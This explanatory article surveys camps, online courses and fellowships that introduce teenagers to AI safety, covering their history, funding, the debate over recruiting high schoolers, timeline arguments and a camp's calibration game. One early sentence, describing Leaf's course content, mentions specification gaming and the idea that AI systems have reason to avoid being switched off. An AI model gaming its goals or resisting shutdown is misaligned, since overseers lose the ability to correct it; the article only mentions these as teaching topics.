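# Extracurricular programs introducing high school students to AI safety

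## What these programs are and where they came from

Extracurricular AI safety programs for high school students are camps, online courses, research fellowships and contests that introduce teenagers to the harms artificial intelligence might do and to the work of preventing them. The oldest, a summer camp for mathematically gifted students in the United States, began in 2012. For most of the next decade, the field consisted of little else besides that camp and its European offshoot, each with about thirty students at a time. Online programs have since made the field much larger. Two of them, now under the same legal organization, received a combined total of more than 11,000 applications in 2026.

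AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophes. The field is broad. When OpenAI (2026) announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers, its priorities included ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. A system can be aligned with its user and still be unsafe, for example if it helps a criminal plan an attack. Courses for teenagers tend to introduce alignment through puzzles. An earlier version of the AI course from Leaf, an online program that began in Britain, had lessons on specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent, and on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched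 off. The same unit also covered bias and deepfakes.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A disaster could kill millions of people without meeting this definition.

Many of the founders and much of the early money came from two overlapping communities, effective altruism (EA) and the rationality community. EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways to do the most good, and many of its members prioritize existential risk. The rationality community centers on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. Its members were worried about advanced AI long before chatbots made that worry common. Parents who look up the staff of one of these camps will probably see both communities mentioned.

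### Risk-focused programs and general AI programs

A risk-focused program is a program for teenagers whose founders or funders want more people to work on existential risk or related causes. A general AI program is a camp, course or contest that teaches AI as a subject or skill, with safety or ethics as one part at most. These categories depend on a program's purpose rather than its curriculum. The 2012 camp, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, teaches type theory, topology, statistics and financial markets alongside AI safety, according to SPARC. PAIR's *FAQs* describe the subject of a newer European camp, the Program on AI and Reasoning, as current AI systems, mathematical theories of human minds and how the two relate, in a summary that does not mention risk. Students at the University of Maryland's *TRAILS AI Camp*, a general program, spend three weeks on trust in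 AI and its ethical dilemmas, and may well hear more about the harms of AI per hour than students at either risk-focused camp.

General AI programs also vary considerably. UCSF AI4ALL offers San Francisco public school students a ten-week unpaid internship in biomedical research using data and computation. UCSF (2026) chose 12 interns from 41 applicants. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Scholars* is a free four-week program on campus for rising seniors. Its 2026 session runs from June 20 to July 18, according to a third-party listing, Blueprint4's *Carnegie Mellon's Pre-College Programs*. Inspirit AI, a commercial provider, charges $1,400 for college-preparation workshops and 25 hours of live online classes, according to its *AI Scholars Program Overview*.

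Some of these programs mention ethics in their descriptions. TRAILS, the institute behind the Maryland camp, also runs one at George Washington University, where 20 students discuss ethics and use Excel, Python and AI to model decisions in energy, transportation, policy and business. The University of Oklahoma's *AI Summer Camp*, new in 2026, has "ethical thinking" among its aims, along with creativity, collaboration and presentation skills. In these programs, ethics means trust and responsible design. Families who want a teenager to learn about catastrophic risk, or who would rather avoid the subject, can't tell from the word "ethics" whether a program covers it.

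### From one camp to a network

According to Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, five AI researchers and safety advocates created SPARC: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang. They reasoned that AI was more likely to turn out well if the people building it were thoughtful and broad-minded, and that strong math students had blind spots, such as social skills, that more math would not fix. Each summer they invited 30 to 35 students for two weeks. In 2016 and 2017, instructors gave more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk, including one by Christiano called "Irresponsible Futurism".

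Accounts differ on how far the founders meant the camp as recruitment. Zhang, who directs it, told Davey that instructors discuss effective altruism a lot "but we don't push the students to become EA." A former student, in the LessWrong post *SPARC applications are now live*, wrote that people around CFAR started the camp "to get math students interested in AI alignment and EA" and that its focus had since widened. The student's account of the founding is second-hand, but Salamon's role as a co-founder of CFAR makes it somewhat more credible. The two accounts can both be true, since Zhang was describing how the instructors teach and the student was describing why the founders set up the camp. SPARC has run every year since 2012, now for about ten days, and still lists "more safety oriented" AI literacy among the skills it teaches. Its safety instructors have worked at MATS, which trains AI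 safety researchers under mentors, and at BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

EuroSPARC, a European camp affiliated with the American one, began in 2016. According to PAIR, it became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), which ran in Britain under that name in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 Jan Kulveit became director and operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. More funding from 2022 allowed the team to run several camps a year, some in Asia, and in 2023 it put them under one brand, FABRIC. PAIR began that summer as an experimental variation on ESPR focused on AI and cognition.

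Davey described ESPR in 2018 as "explicitly focused on AI risk", but that description is a poor guide to the current camp. FABRIC's *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026* lists AI as one topic alongside game theory, cryptography, mathematical logic, communication and cognitive science. FABRIC has also reduced its range of camps. It ran a traveling camp, the Wandering Applied Rationality Program, in Oxford in March 2024 and its Asian camp in Taiwan in February 2025, but scheduled only ESPR and PAIR for 2026.

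Some organizers moved their programs online to reach more students than residential programs could hold. Leaf ran three residential programs before trying four types of online fellowship, and its managing director came to favor the online ones as cost-effective and "highly scalable". In July 2022 Peter McIntyre, who had worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, announced Non-Trivial as "an EA learning platform for teenagers". The EA Forum post *Non-Trivial* puts its funding at that point at $1 million, from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, both large backers of EA causes. The Atlas Fellowship, which offered large scholarships to high school students, also dates from 2022, when EA funding was plentiful. Non-Trivial soon became a more demanding program. *Non-Trivial Fellowship* describes the eight-week online fellowship that McIntyre opened in January 2023 for pre-university students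 aged 14 to 20, with a $500 scholarship for each to start a research, policy or entrepreneurial project. The fellowships received more than 25,000 applications in their first year.

Leaf accepted only UK students until winter 2026. Its AI course was free at the time and reached sixth-formers through notices such as STEM Learning's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, which advertised talks by professionals working on existential risks from AI and help with university applications. For the winter 2026 cohort, Leaf opened admission to students worldwide and replaced donations with sliding-scale tuition. Students from more than 30 countries took part.

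Leaf and Non-Trivial's *Applications are now open!*, their joint call for early 2026, says the two organizations were exploring a formal integration. By late summer this had partly happened. Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* reports that Non-Trivial had come under the nonprofit umbrella of Leaf Inc., with Jonah Boucher as full-time leader and the programs still distinct. That year, 684 students had graduated from Leaf's courses and 125 from the Non-Trivial fellowship, while SPARC, ESPR and PAIR together take about 90 students a year. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a five-week course is a much less immersive experience than living at a camp for ten days, but they show that teenagers are now most likely to meet these ideas through Leaf and Non-Trivial.

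### Newcomers, clubs and the programs of 2026

The newest risk-focused program is for even younger students. *Inspiring India's Middle-Schoolers to pursue AI Safety, Governance, and X-Risk Work* is a funding proposal on Manifund by Aashka Patel, who had already given ten workshops to more than 300 students in grades six to eight in two cities in Gujarat. Each workshop begins with an hour's introduction to AI risk. Interested students go on to daily half-hour peer sessions, and Patel plans a championship with rounds from school to national level, modeled on the Science Olympiad. Patel says the aim is to build an "early funnel" into AI safety before the students are drawn into careers building AI. The proposal has received funding for its next phase, which Patel planned as 50 workshops in ten cities. The evidence so far is of students' enthusiasm, with nine in ten saying they wanted the daily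 sessions. However, schools restricted those sessions to protect exam preparation, and when a commenter asked about participation, Patel answered that there was little quantitative data.

Youth advocacy groups have also taught students about AI. Sneha Revanur launched Encode in July 2020 while in high school. By early 2024, it had more than 50 chapters and had reached more than 20,000 high school and college students through workshops on the implications of AI, taught from its own curriculum. Its leaders' best-known work is political, including a campaign against federal measures that would have overridden state AI safety laws, and teenagers are more likely to join Encode to campaign than to take a course.

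School clubs are less common, and high schools do not yet seem to have anything like the AI safety groups at universities. The closest equivalent is MIT Media Lab's *Student Voices in AI Club*, a 12-week program being tested in several American school districts. Students survey local opinion and propose rules for using AI in their own schools. This teaches a kind of governance, but the program covers AI use in schools rather than catastrophic risk.

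The programs offered in 2026 differed more in price than in subject. Non-Trivial, whose two stages are described in *Online incubator with mentorship*, is free by default and takes donations.

| Program | Kind | Format | Ages | Length | Price to the family | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | Risk-focused | Residential, US | High school | About 10 days | Free | Reasoning skills, agency and AI literacy |
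| FABRIC's ESPR | Risk-focused | Residential, UK | 16–19 | 10 days | Free; travel scholarships | Understanding oneself and the world |
| PAIR | Risk-focused | Residential, UK | 16–21 | 10 days | Free; travel scholarships | Understanding AI, minds and how they relate |
| Leaf courses | Risk-focused | Online | 15–19 | 5 weeks, about 5 hours a week | Sliding tuition, free if needed | Applying academic talent to global problems |
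| Non-Trivial | Risk-focused | Online | 14 to 19 or 20 (listings differ) | 4-week foundations, then a selective 8-week fellowship | Free by default | Original projects that improve the world |
| TRAILS camps | General | Non-residential, Washington area | High school | 3 weeks | Ask the host university | Trustworthy and ethical use of AI |
| Carnegie Mellon University AI Scholars | General | Residential, US | Rising seniors, 16–18 | 4 weeks | Free | Exploring AI through classes and research |
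| Inspirit AI Scholars | General | Online | Grades 9–12 | 25 hours | $1,400 | Learning AI and preparing for college |
| University of Oklahoma camp | General | Day camp | High school | 4 days | $100 | Creativity, teamwork, ethical thinking |

### Who has a stake

Students stand to gain most directly. Leaf's summer courses offer seminars with Oxbridge and Ivy League mentors, college and job-search advice, and a global community of peers, according to their flyer (Leaf, 2026). But students' choice of career is also at stake. After the winter 2026 courses, 82.5% of Leaf's participants reported that their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted, which Leaf counts as a success. The figure doesn't show which way their views shifted, which a parent might want to know.

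Parents worry about these programs and increasingly pay some of the cost. A camp in Somerset may be a sixteen-year-old's first trip abroad alone, so PAIR's staff meet every minor at the airport. Parents worry less about online programs, which they have only recently begun paying for. They paid $59,000 in tuition for Leaf's summer 2026 cohort, which was free for families who asked.

The programs also employ and train the people who run them. Non-Trivial and Leaf employed 42 young adults and report that many used the experience to get or improve work at other organizations in the field.

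The programs' funders have different interests. Open Philanthropy had given ESPR $510,000 by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*. Carina Initiatives now supports both ESPR, according to the camp's *FAQ*, and the combined Leaf and Non-Trivial, so one grantmaker is important to most of the risk-focused programs. SPARC has $120,000 from quantitative trading firms, which compete with AI safety for much of the same mathematical talent. Its organizers would like not to depend on those firms alone.

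Organizations that do AI safety research want new recruits. OpenAI gave developing "the next generation of talent" as a purpose of its 2026 fellowship, and programs for teenagers are at the start of the same talent pipeline, the series of programs that takes people from first contact with a field to a job in it. Organizations in the field get some of the benefit well before any student takes a job. Leaf's application form for its winter 2026 courses generated roughly 7,000 newsletter subscriptions for six partner organizations, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety, and Leaf estimated that these were worth $32,000 to $75,000 to those organizations. Leaf accepted about 440 of its 3,901 applicants, so even if everyone it accepted had subscribed to all six newsletters, most of the subscriptions must have come from teenagers it turned down.

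## Deciding whether to reach students before university

An organizer or funder who wants more people working on AI safety can look for them among high school students, university students or people with established careers. The usual argument for high schools is that many members of EA say they wish they had found its ideas sooner. Between 2012 and 2019, several teams went into schools for this reason, mostly to talk about charity. So few students stayed involved that many people in EA lost confidence in the whole age group. Whether that loss of confidence was justified depends on what those teams did.

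### What the school visits achieved

In 2019, Catherine Low, a former teacher who managed Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), compiled reports on attempts to teach EA ideas to students aged 13 to 18. The lessons covered ethics, comparing charities, animal welfare and careers, with existential risk as one topic among many.

Run to Better Days, a relay of about 1,000 km along the Australian coast, had the largest audience. Its runners, mostly medical students, stopped to give talks and had spoken to about 35,000 people since 2012, most of them in high school. They also gave away some 2,500 copies of Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. The organizers knew of two listeners whom the talks had greatly influenced, both university students. One of them, Peter McIntyre, later founded Non-Trivial. The runners lived hundreds of kilometers from the younger listeners and thought it inappropriate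 to have much personal contact with schoolchildren, so they could rarely follow up with them.

SHIC tried four ways of reaching high school students. In 2016 it recruited 11 university students in six countries to set up groups in high schools, but no groups formed. It also asked high school students to lead a course for their friends, and held introductory calls with 98 prospective leaders, but only 21 students at seven schools filled in the survey at the end of the course. SHIC thought the number who finished was about four times higher. Low presented the material to about 90 teachers at two conferences, and one reported using it. From January 2018, SHIC paid instructors to teach workshops, either in a single 90-minute visit or for four hours over three visits. By the end of that year they had taught 2,580 students.

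Nineteen of the 20 teachers who answered a survey were satisfied with the workshops. SHIC then offered advanced workshops to students who wanted more. In the classroom, 18% of students had said they were interested, but after SHIC sent 392 invitations, five students came to the first session and two of them came to the second. SHIC then suspended the program.

The best results came from Low's own classroom. In 2016 and 2017 Low taught a 16-hour course to 41 senior students at a girls' school in New Zealand. Two of them kept up a visible interest, and one switched from medicine to microbiology to work on global public health risks. The numbers are small, but the rate was far better than in the workshops. Low thought this was because the students already knew their teacher and could keep coming back after the course. Long contact did not always work this well. Jamie Harris, who taught the same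 curriculum in a club at a college near London, started with about 20 students one year and 15 the next, and about half dropped out each time. None accepted an offer to talk further about their career plans.

Brenton Mayer, a former coordinator of the run who had moved to 80,000 Hours, added up the results of all the projects in Low's compilation, which had taken more than five years of full-time-equivalent work. He judged that three students had joined university groups or changed career plans and would not have done so otherwise. Another 10 to 20 had cut down on meat or started fundraisers, and the projects had raised less than $20,000 for recommended charities. That is more than a year and a half of work for each of the first three students, which Mayer thought poor compared with running a university group.

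The contributors drew different conclusions. Low thought the work had not been a particularly effective use of resources. Mayer did not want to rule out high schools, but said anyone considering them "should be pretty concerned by this data". Baxter Bullock, who co-founded SHIC, believed it had stopped because it could not see its impact, which might still have been large. The decisions that matter, such as what to study or what to do with an inheritance, come years after a workshop, and SHIC had looked for effects within months. Of the 662 students its three-month survey reached, 58 responded, so the survey could have missed a good deal.

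Almost none of SHIC's students came when it offered them more, so for short workshops, Mayer's reading fits the evidence better than Bullock's. Bullock is right that the surveys were too weak to rule out a delayed effect. The students SHIC taught in 2018 are now in their mid-twenties, so a new survey could look for the effects Bullock expected.

Low and Mayer agreed on an exception for highly targeted outreach. Low thought a longer program might work if it could attract very promising students, perhaps by carrying an elite university's name. Mayer wanted to see data from SPARC, an American camp for gifted math students, and expected that good results would change his mind about such outreach.

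### The case for choosing students carefully

*Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Shlegeris, 2020) makes this exception its main argument. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought the school projects had disappointed because they were short and unselective, and that the students' age mattered little. He expected that showing a few videos to a few hundred ordinary university students would achieve just as little. The successful university groups choose from thousands of students at institutions that have already selected for curiosity and openness, and they stay in touch with the students they choose for months. Among programs for teenagers, only SPARC and ESPR came close to this, and he knew "a decent number" of their alumni who had gone on to work on causes he considered important.

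Shlegeris saw several advantages in starting younger, assuming equal selection and contact time. Students who learn about these ideas at 16 can take them into account when they choose a degree. They have more free time than older people, especially between school and university, and fewer organizations compete for it. They also have more years in which to practice reasoning well. He also listed as an advantage that younger people may be easier to persuade because they expect less knowledge from the person persuading them. This would help recruitment, but it would also make a student's agreement weaker evidence that the ideas are sound.

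He listed drawbacks too. Talent is less concentrated in high schools than in top universities, and harder to judge. Students who take up EA early may stop doing math for fun, or neglect grades and college applications. He also worried about disorientation and abuse. Several commenters objected to his talk of "converting" teenagers.

The strongest replies were about the years between the program and a job. Peter Hurford, who had thought a lot about SHIC, pointed out that a high school recruit could lose interest during four years of university before doing any direct work. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours added that an organizer can talk to a university student about moving city or joining an organization, steps that tend to keep people involved. A high school student has to find a good university group first. On this view, camps for teenagers depend on university groups, so a funder should make sure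 those groups are good before paying for the camps.

Hurford also warned that good students are practiced at pleasing adults in authority and may endorse views they don't hold very firmly. Harris had seen something similar in the club near London, where one of the keenest members supported a malaria charity yet insisted that a newspaper should raise money for guide dogs instead because that was more tractable. Organizers who judge a program by students' enthusiasm on the last day will easily mistake agreement for firm belief.

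Todd also objected that there is less EA advice to give a teenager than a graduate. 80,000 Hours believes that some causes are more than 100 times better than others, judged by a person's own values, and that few people know this. The advice for a 16-year-old is to go to a good university, take quantitative subjects and do interesting projects, which ambitious students hear anyway. But Todd accepted that four extra years to think about causes could be valuable.

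Leaf later tested part of this with an online course about choosing a degree, which it offered in early 2023 alongside one about pressing global problems. Harris (2024), who was by then running Leaf, reports in *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* that the degree course attracted less interest than expected but changed what some students planned to study. So advice can change these decisions, though the result doesn't show that the new choices were better.

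Todd's objection is also weaker for AI safety than for careers in general, since a student may not know that the field exists. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes the career history of Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker there in technical AI safety. In high school, Nadeau already believed that human-level AI would arrive within his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know that anyone was working on the problem, which he could have learned from an afternoon's conversation.

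Both sides also cited the ages at which people had joined EA. Shlegeris recalled that about two-thirds of the people at a small workshop had heard of it before they were 18. Todd responded with the 2019 EA Survey, in which the most engaged respondents had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. Fewer than 5% of all respondents had heard of it before 18. Engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20. People who started at 17 were about as engaged as those who started at 22 or 23, and those who started at 15 or 16 were somewhat less engaged, though the samples were small.

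An organizer needs to know what share of suitable 16-year-olds would stay involved, but these figures don't show that. A survey of current members or a show of hands at a workshop leaves out the people who heard about EA at 16 and drifted away. Commenters could offer only impressions of how many stay. One could not think of anybody in Britain or the EU who had come through SPARC, its European camp or SHIC and was working full-time on EA. Another, who had looked at similar programs, was excited about the careers of one participant in three, but admitted to having had an incentive to be optimistic. The European camp was then only four years old, and most of its alumni were still students.

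Later programs follow Shlegeris's advice more than SHIC's example. Leaf is selective, and the 320 students who earned certificates in winter 2026 each put in at least 25 hours. Half of the students it accepted had had no contact with EA, 80,000 Hours or similar sources in the previous three months, so Leaf is not only reaching teenagers who are already involved. Leaf and Non-Trivial report that more than 40 of their alumni now have a named role or fellowship at an EA or AI safety organization. This figure is not directly comparable to Mayer's three, because Mayer counted only students who would not have become involved otherwise. Some of the 40 probably would have, since the programs select for talent and altruism.

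### What the delay costs

Even a student who stays interested takes longer to become useful if recruited in high school. Shlegeris accounted for this delay with a discount rate, the share of its value that work loses for each year it comes later. At a rate of *r*, recruiting a student who is *n* years younger is worth (1 − *r*)ⁿ times as much as recruiting an equally promising older one. A first-year high school student is about four years younger than a first-year university student, so at 10% a year, recruiting the younger student is worth 0.9⁴, or about 66%, as much. Shlegeris thought high school students might well be 35% cheaper to recruit, which would make up the difference.

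The answer depends heavily on the discount rate. At 30% a year, the same student is worth 0.7⁴, or 24%, as much as an undergraduate, so an organizer would have to recruit about four high school students with the resources needed to recruit one undergraduate. A 10% rate suits someone who expects AI safety to need people for decades. At 30%, the value of a year's work halves in just under two years, which makes sense only if the most important work has to happen soon.

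Age matters too, and few risk-focused programs take 14-year-olds. The table applies the formula to other ages, taking an 18-year-old starting university as 100%.

| Age when recruited | Value at 10% a year | Value at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 81% | 49% |
| 14 | 66% | 24% |
| 12 | 53% | 12% |

At 16, a typical age for students in these programs, the penalty is modest at the lower rate and about half at the higher one. For the Indian workshops in grades six to eight, the penalty is severe at 30%, so their cost per student who eventually works in the field would need to be extremely low.

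But a constant rate is a crude way to represent beliefs about AI. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known people to expect very rapid progress. As of early 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do nearly all remote jobs by the end of 2027, but also a 24% chance that this would take until after 2035. His forecast implied a 44% chance that AI would still not be able to do so at the end of 2028, when 2025's university freshmen would have graduated. For 2025's high school freshmen, who would graduate from university by the end of 2032, the chance was 30%. That is 68% of the chance for university freshmen, close to what Shlegeris got with his 10% rate.

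Someone with Kokotajlo's forecast should therefore be pessimistic about both students, and only slightly more pessimistic about the younger one. Short timelines weaken the case for high school programs most when the alternative is reaching someone who could start work this year.

### The argument from short timelines

The 2025 organizer had this comparison in mind, arguing that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work, and so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". The post therefore advised university groups to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. On this view, recruiting a 16-year-old is even harder to justify than recruiting an 18-year-old. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends recruiting mid-career professionals, who might need only a week of reading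 and a weekend workshop before they could contribute.

The main objection is that newcomers to AI safety sometimes become useful quickly. A commenter on the 2025 advice replied that people with little experience had often produced some of the field's best work, and that undergraduates would often be a better choice than graduate students over two years. The same disagreement came up in 2026 in the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One commenter, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of the people entering the field in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. This commenter would already give less priority to the early stages of recruitment. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, and very little from research. Helping people understand the situation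 may suit a young person better than research does.

Even people who found the argument unconvincing in general made an exception for high school students. One commenter on the same post argued that short timelines "somewhat" weaken the case for working with this age group but hardly affect the case for working with older people, because many people do useful work within a year of getting involved. A few teenagers do move that fast. Non-Trivial and Leaf list alumni who have written AI legislation that became state law or done research at MATS. But most students who finish a five-week course at 16 still have the rest of school and a degree ahead of them.

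In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the research organization Forethought compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It judged outreach to high school and college students "much less valuable" in the 2027 world than in the other two. But it also argued that planners should multiply how likely each world is by how much a person can do in it. A funder may have more influence in the 2035 world, where there is time to train people and build organizations for them to join. Some of that work has to start now, because training a researcher takes years.

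*Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world* (2026), by a first-year university student, compares the expected value of a sprint into safety research with that of a slower path through university. The sprint achieves 5 units of good if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while the slow path achieves 0 and 50. With even odds, the sprint is worth 3.5 and the slow path 25, and the sprint is worth more only if the chance of short timelines is above about 91%. The student made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on the 50. If the slow path would achieve 10 instead, the threshold falls to about 62%. A funder can make the same calculation for a high school program, but has to defend the estimate of what its students will achieve later.

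Another reason not to plan only for the shortest timelines is that governments or companies might slow AI development. If they did, a generation of young workers who understood the risks would be very useful, so the value of a program for teenagers depends partly on whether that happens.

Some critics would avoid this age group regardless of the forecast. In *Joey's quick takes*, Joey wrote that recruiting anyone under 20 "always makes me cringe", partly because it feels like targeting the naive and partly because people that young are far from having an impact and have plenty of time to lose interest. But he found EA in his early twenties and thinks he would have benefited from hearing about it as a teenager.

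The programs are continuing. Non-Trivial and Leaf have funding for several years and plan to take 1,600 students in their flagship programs in the coming year, about twice as many as in 2026. Neither this plan nor FABRIC's call for applicants to its 2026 camps discusses when advanced AI might arrive. This matters little to applicants and parents, since a good course is worth taking whenever it arrives. A funder trying to reduce AI risk should ask the organizers when they expect advanced AI and what they expect a 16-year-old to have done by then.

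Whether to run a program also depends on what else the organizers could do with their time. One commenter on the 2025 advice regretted many of the hours they spent starting an AI safety club in college, because direct work turned out to matter much more and they could have spent those hours learning to do it. People who could be doing safety research this year give up more by running a summer camp than people who would otherwise be teaching.

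## Running a residential camp

A residential camp takes a lot of adults' time for a small number of students. FABRIC's summer camps, ESPR and PAIR, each expect about 30 students and a dozen staff at a country house, or one adult for every two or three students. ESPR's instructors include academics, entrepreneurs, musicians and expert forecasters, who leave their normal lives for two weeks to teach. SPARC teaches its 30 or so students in groups of six to eight, according to SPARC's *Student life*. It therefore needs four or five classes running at once to occupy everyone.

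The camps settled on about ten days after trying other lengths. The European pilot lasted eight days, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support*. Its successor, ESPR, began as a two-week workshop for about 40 students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — European Summer Program on Rationality*. *SPARC* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides by one of the founders, describes the American camp as 12 days long, with 30 hours of class.

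FABRIC ran the Asian Spring Program on Rationality (ASPR) twice in Taiwan, in English, and listed nearly the same subjects as for ESPR. When FABRIC announced the first run, it was still looking for people in the region to tell students about it. The Wandering Applied Rationality Program (WARP), a joint project with SPARC, changes format every year. After the Oxford camp, WARP became an alumni event in California in 2025, with no public applications.

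### A day at camp

ESPR's published example day begins at nine with breakfast and "morning meta", a meeting for requests, announcements and reflection on the day before. Three classes fill the rest of the morning. The first teaches Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, and applies it to questions such as how much a positive test result should raise a patient's estimate of their chance of having a disease. In the second, students discuss why talented people so rarely set ambitious goals and carry them out, then look for what is stopping them personally. The third, "Defense against the dark arts", covers rhetoric that gets people to do things that reasons wouldn't persuade them to do, with fairly ordinary examples such as a car salesperson who claims that a deal ends today.

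After lunch, students go on a "boggle walk", looking for things they have never really thought about, such as what discolored a patch of wall or how people learned to mass-produce chairs. The last class of the day covers ways to mislead with statistics without stating anything false. At five o'clock, students lead sessions on anything from swing dancing to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. After dinner there are lightning talks, then stargazing and, at midnight, mathematics. The staff's daytime sessions take up about six hours of a day that lasts more than fifteen, and the classes are optional.

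SPARC's day is similar but more regular. Students attend three seminars in the morning, choose electives and activities in the afternoon, and hear a speaker at seven. They spend two rest days on outings and activities, which may include improv, board games or a "Fermithon", a contest in estimating quantities from very little information. An 11-day camp with two rest days can fit at most 27 hours of morning seminars, close to the 30 hours of class in Christiano's slides.

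Organizers at both camps think the time outside class is at least as important as the classes. SPARC made half its classes optional in 2017, at the suggestion of Ofer Grossman, a former student who had joined the staff. According to Davey, the classes stayed full, but the founders had come to think that the conversations afterwards often helped students more, so they scheduled one-on-one time and group discussions. ESPR reports that its alumni "consistently" say the classes aren't the point. In *SPARC applications are now live*, a former student who had already read about many of the same ideas on LessWrong says that meeting ambitious people of the same age made them feel real. These accounts come from people who liked the camps enough to write about them or stay in touch. Still, they agree so closely that an organizer should probably worry more about who will be at the camp than about the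 exact list of classes.

### Student projects and guest speakers

Both camps want students to leave with the habit of starting things. ESPR students control the agenda on the final day, and in past years they have taught ultra-fast language learning and persuaded the scientist Stephen Wolfram to give an online talk. SPARC students have written software for playing a real-life version of a Minecraft chase game and built a zip line to carry food between two buildings. SPARC also pays for some projects after the camp. It has helped alumni run math competitions at their colleges and supported others who helped lower-income and international students apply to American universities.

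Invited speakers cover subjects that the staff don't. ESPR has had Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, and Anders Sandberg, who studies the very long-term future. SPARC's recent guests came from the AI company Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the trading firm Citadel, and a former trader at Jane Street teaches its class on markets. Students with the mathematical talent for safety research therefore also hear from people who use the same talent in finance and in building AI. This range benefits students, but a funder who wants more safety researchers should expect some of them to prefer those careers.

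### A class in numbers

SPARC's forecasting class teaches students to calibrate their confidence. People are well calibrated if the things they are 70% sure of turn out to be true about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Most people are overconfident. One way to practice is a game that Andrew Critch, another of SPARC's founders, made with two colleagues in 2012 for the Center for Applied Rationality, which has used it in its workshops. Critch's *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR* explains the game in detail.

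Each question has two possible answers. A player might learn that two people were among the ten richest in the world in 2011 and have to say which was richer. The player picks an answer and states a confidence between 50% and 99%. The score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability the player gave to the correct answer. Someone who says 80% and is right scores 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.8), or 68 points. Someone who says 80% and is wrong gave the correct answer a probability of only 20%, so the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.2), or −132.

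Suppose a student answers ten questions, gets seven right, and states the same confidence for each answer. The last column of the table gives the student's total.

| Stated confidence | Points for a right answer | Points for a wrong answer | Total with seven right out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 26 | −32 | 86 |
| 70% | 49 | −74 | 121 |
| 80% | 68 | −132 | 80 |
| 90% | 85 | −232 | −101 |
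| 99% | 99 | −564 | −999 |

The student does best by saying 70%, the real success rate. At 90%, the seven right answers earn 595 points but the three wrong ones lose 696, so the student ends up below zero despite knowing most of the answers. A student who always flips a coin and says 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores zero, because the answers carry no information.

An instructor who invents a simpler scoring rule can easily teach the wrong lesson. Critch describes a rule that awards or deducts 20 points at 70% confidence and 49 points at 99%. A student who got seven out of ten right would earn 80 points by saying 70% each time and 196 by saying 99%, so the best strategy would be to exaggerate confidence.

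Critch hoped that practice with trivia would improve people's judgment on other subjects, because they rely on the same sense of how sure they are, and invited social scientists to test this. To help with AI risk, the skill would have to transfer to a quite different task. Players learn immediately whether they were right, but students who forecast what AI will do in 2040 can't check their answers until then.

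### How much of the timetable is about AI risk

AI risk was not a stated teaching aim at the first SPARC. In *SPARC 2013 curriculum development workshop*, Critch lists three objectives from 2012 that the instructors expected to keep: mathematical tools for thinking about large-scale decisions, noticing cognitive biases, and practice in productivity and people skills. AI comes up only as "basic machine learning methods", one of the tools.

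By 2015 the organizers had different plans. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, a page about a 2016 grant, quotes SPARC's successful proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In the proposal, the organizers promised to emphasize AI, correcting biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Many classes would cover AI and related technical subjects, but only two would focus specifically on AI's effects on society. Christiano's slides describe explicit discussion of AI's impacts and ethics as new that year.

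Davey's figure of more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk covers 2016 and 2017 together, so each camp had five or six. If each class lasted an hour, they took up between a sixth and a fifth of the 30 hours. Only part of that time was spent on risk. Of the six classes Davey names, three were technical ("Machine Learning", "Tensorflow" and "Optimization"), and one was about doing good in general. A student who attended every class probably spent two or three hours on what AI might do to the world, which fits the two classes in the proposal.

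The current share of class time spent on AI safety is harder to estimate. SPARC told potential donors for 2026 that it has AI safety classes, but the sample classes on its website are about noticing, biases, forecasting and statistics. It doesn't give the hours for any subject, so parents who want to know can ask for the timetable. ESPR's example day includes nothing on AI, but it covers only one of the camp's ten days.

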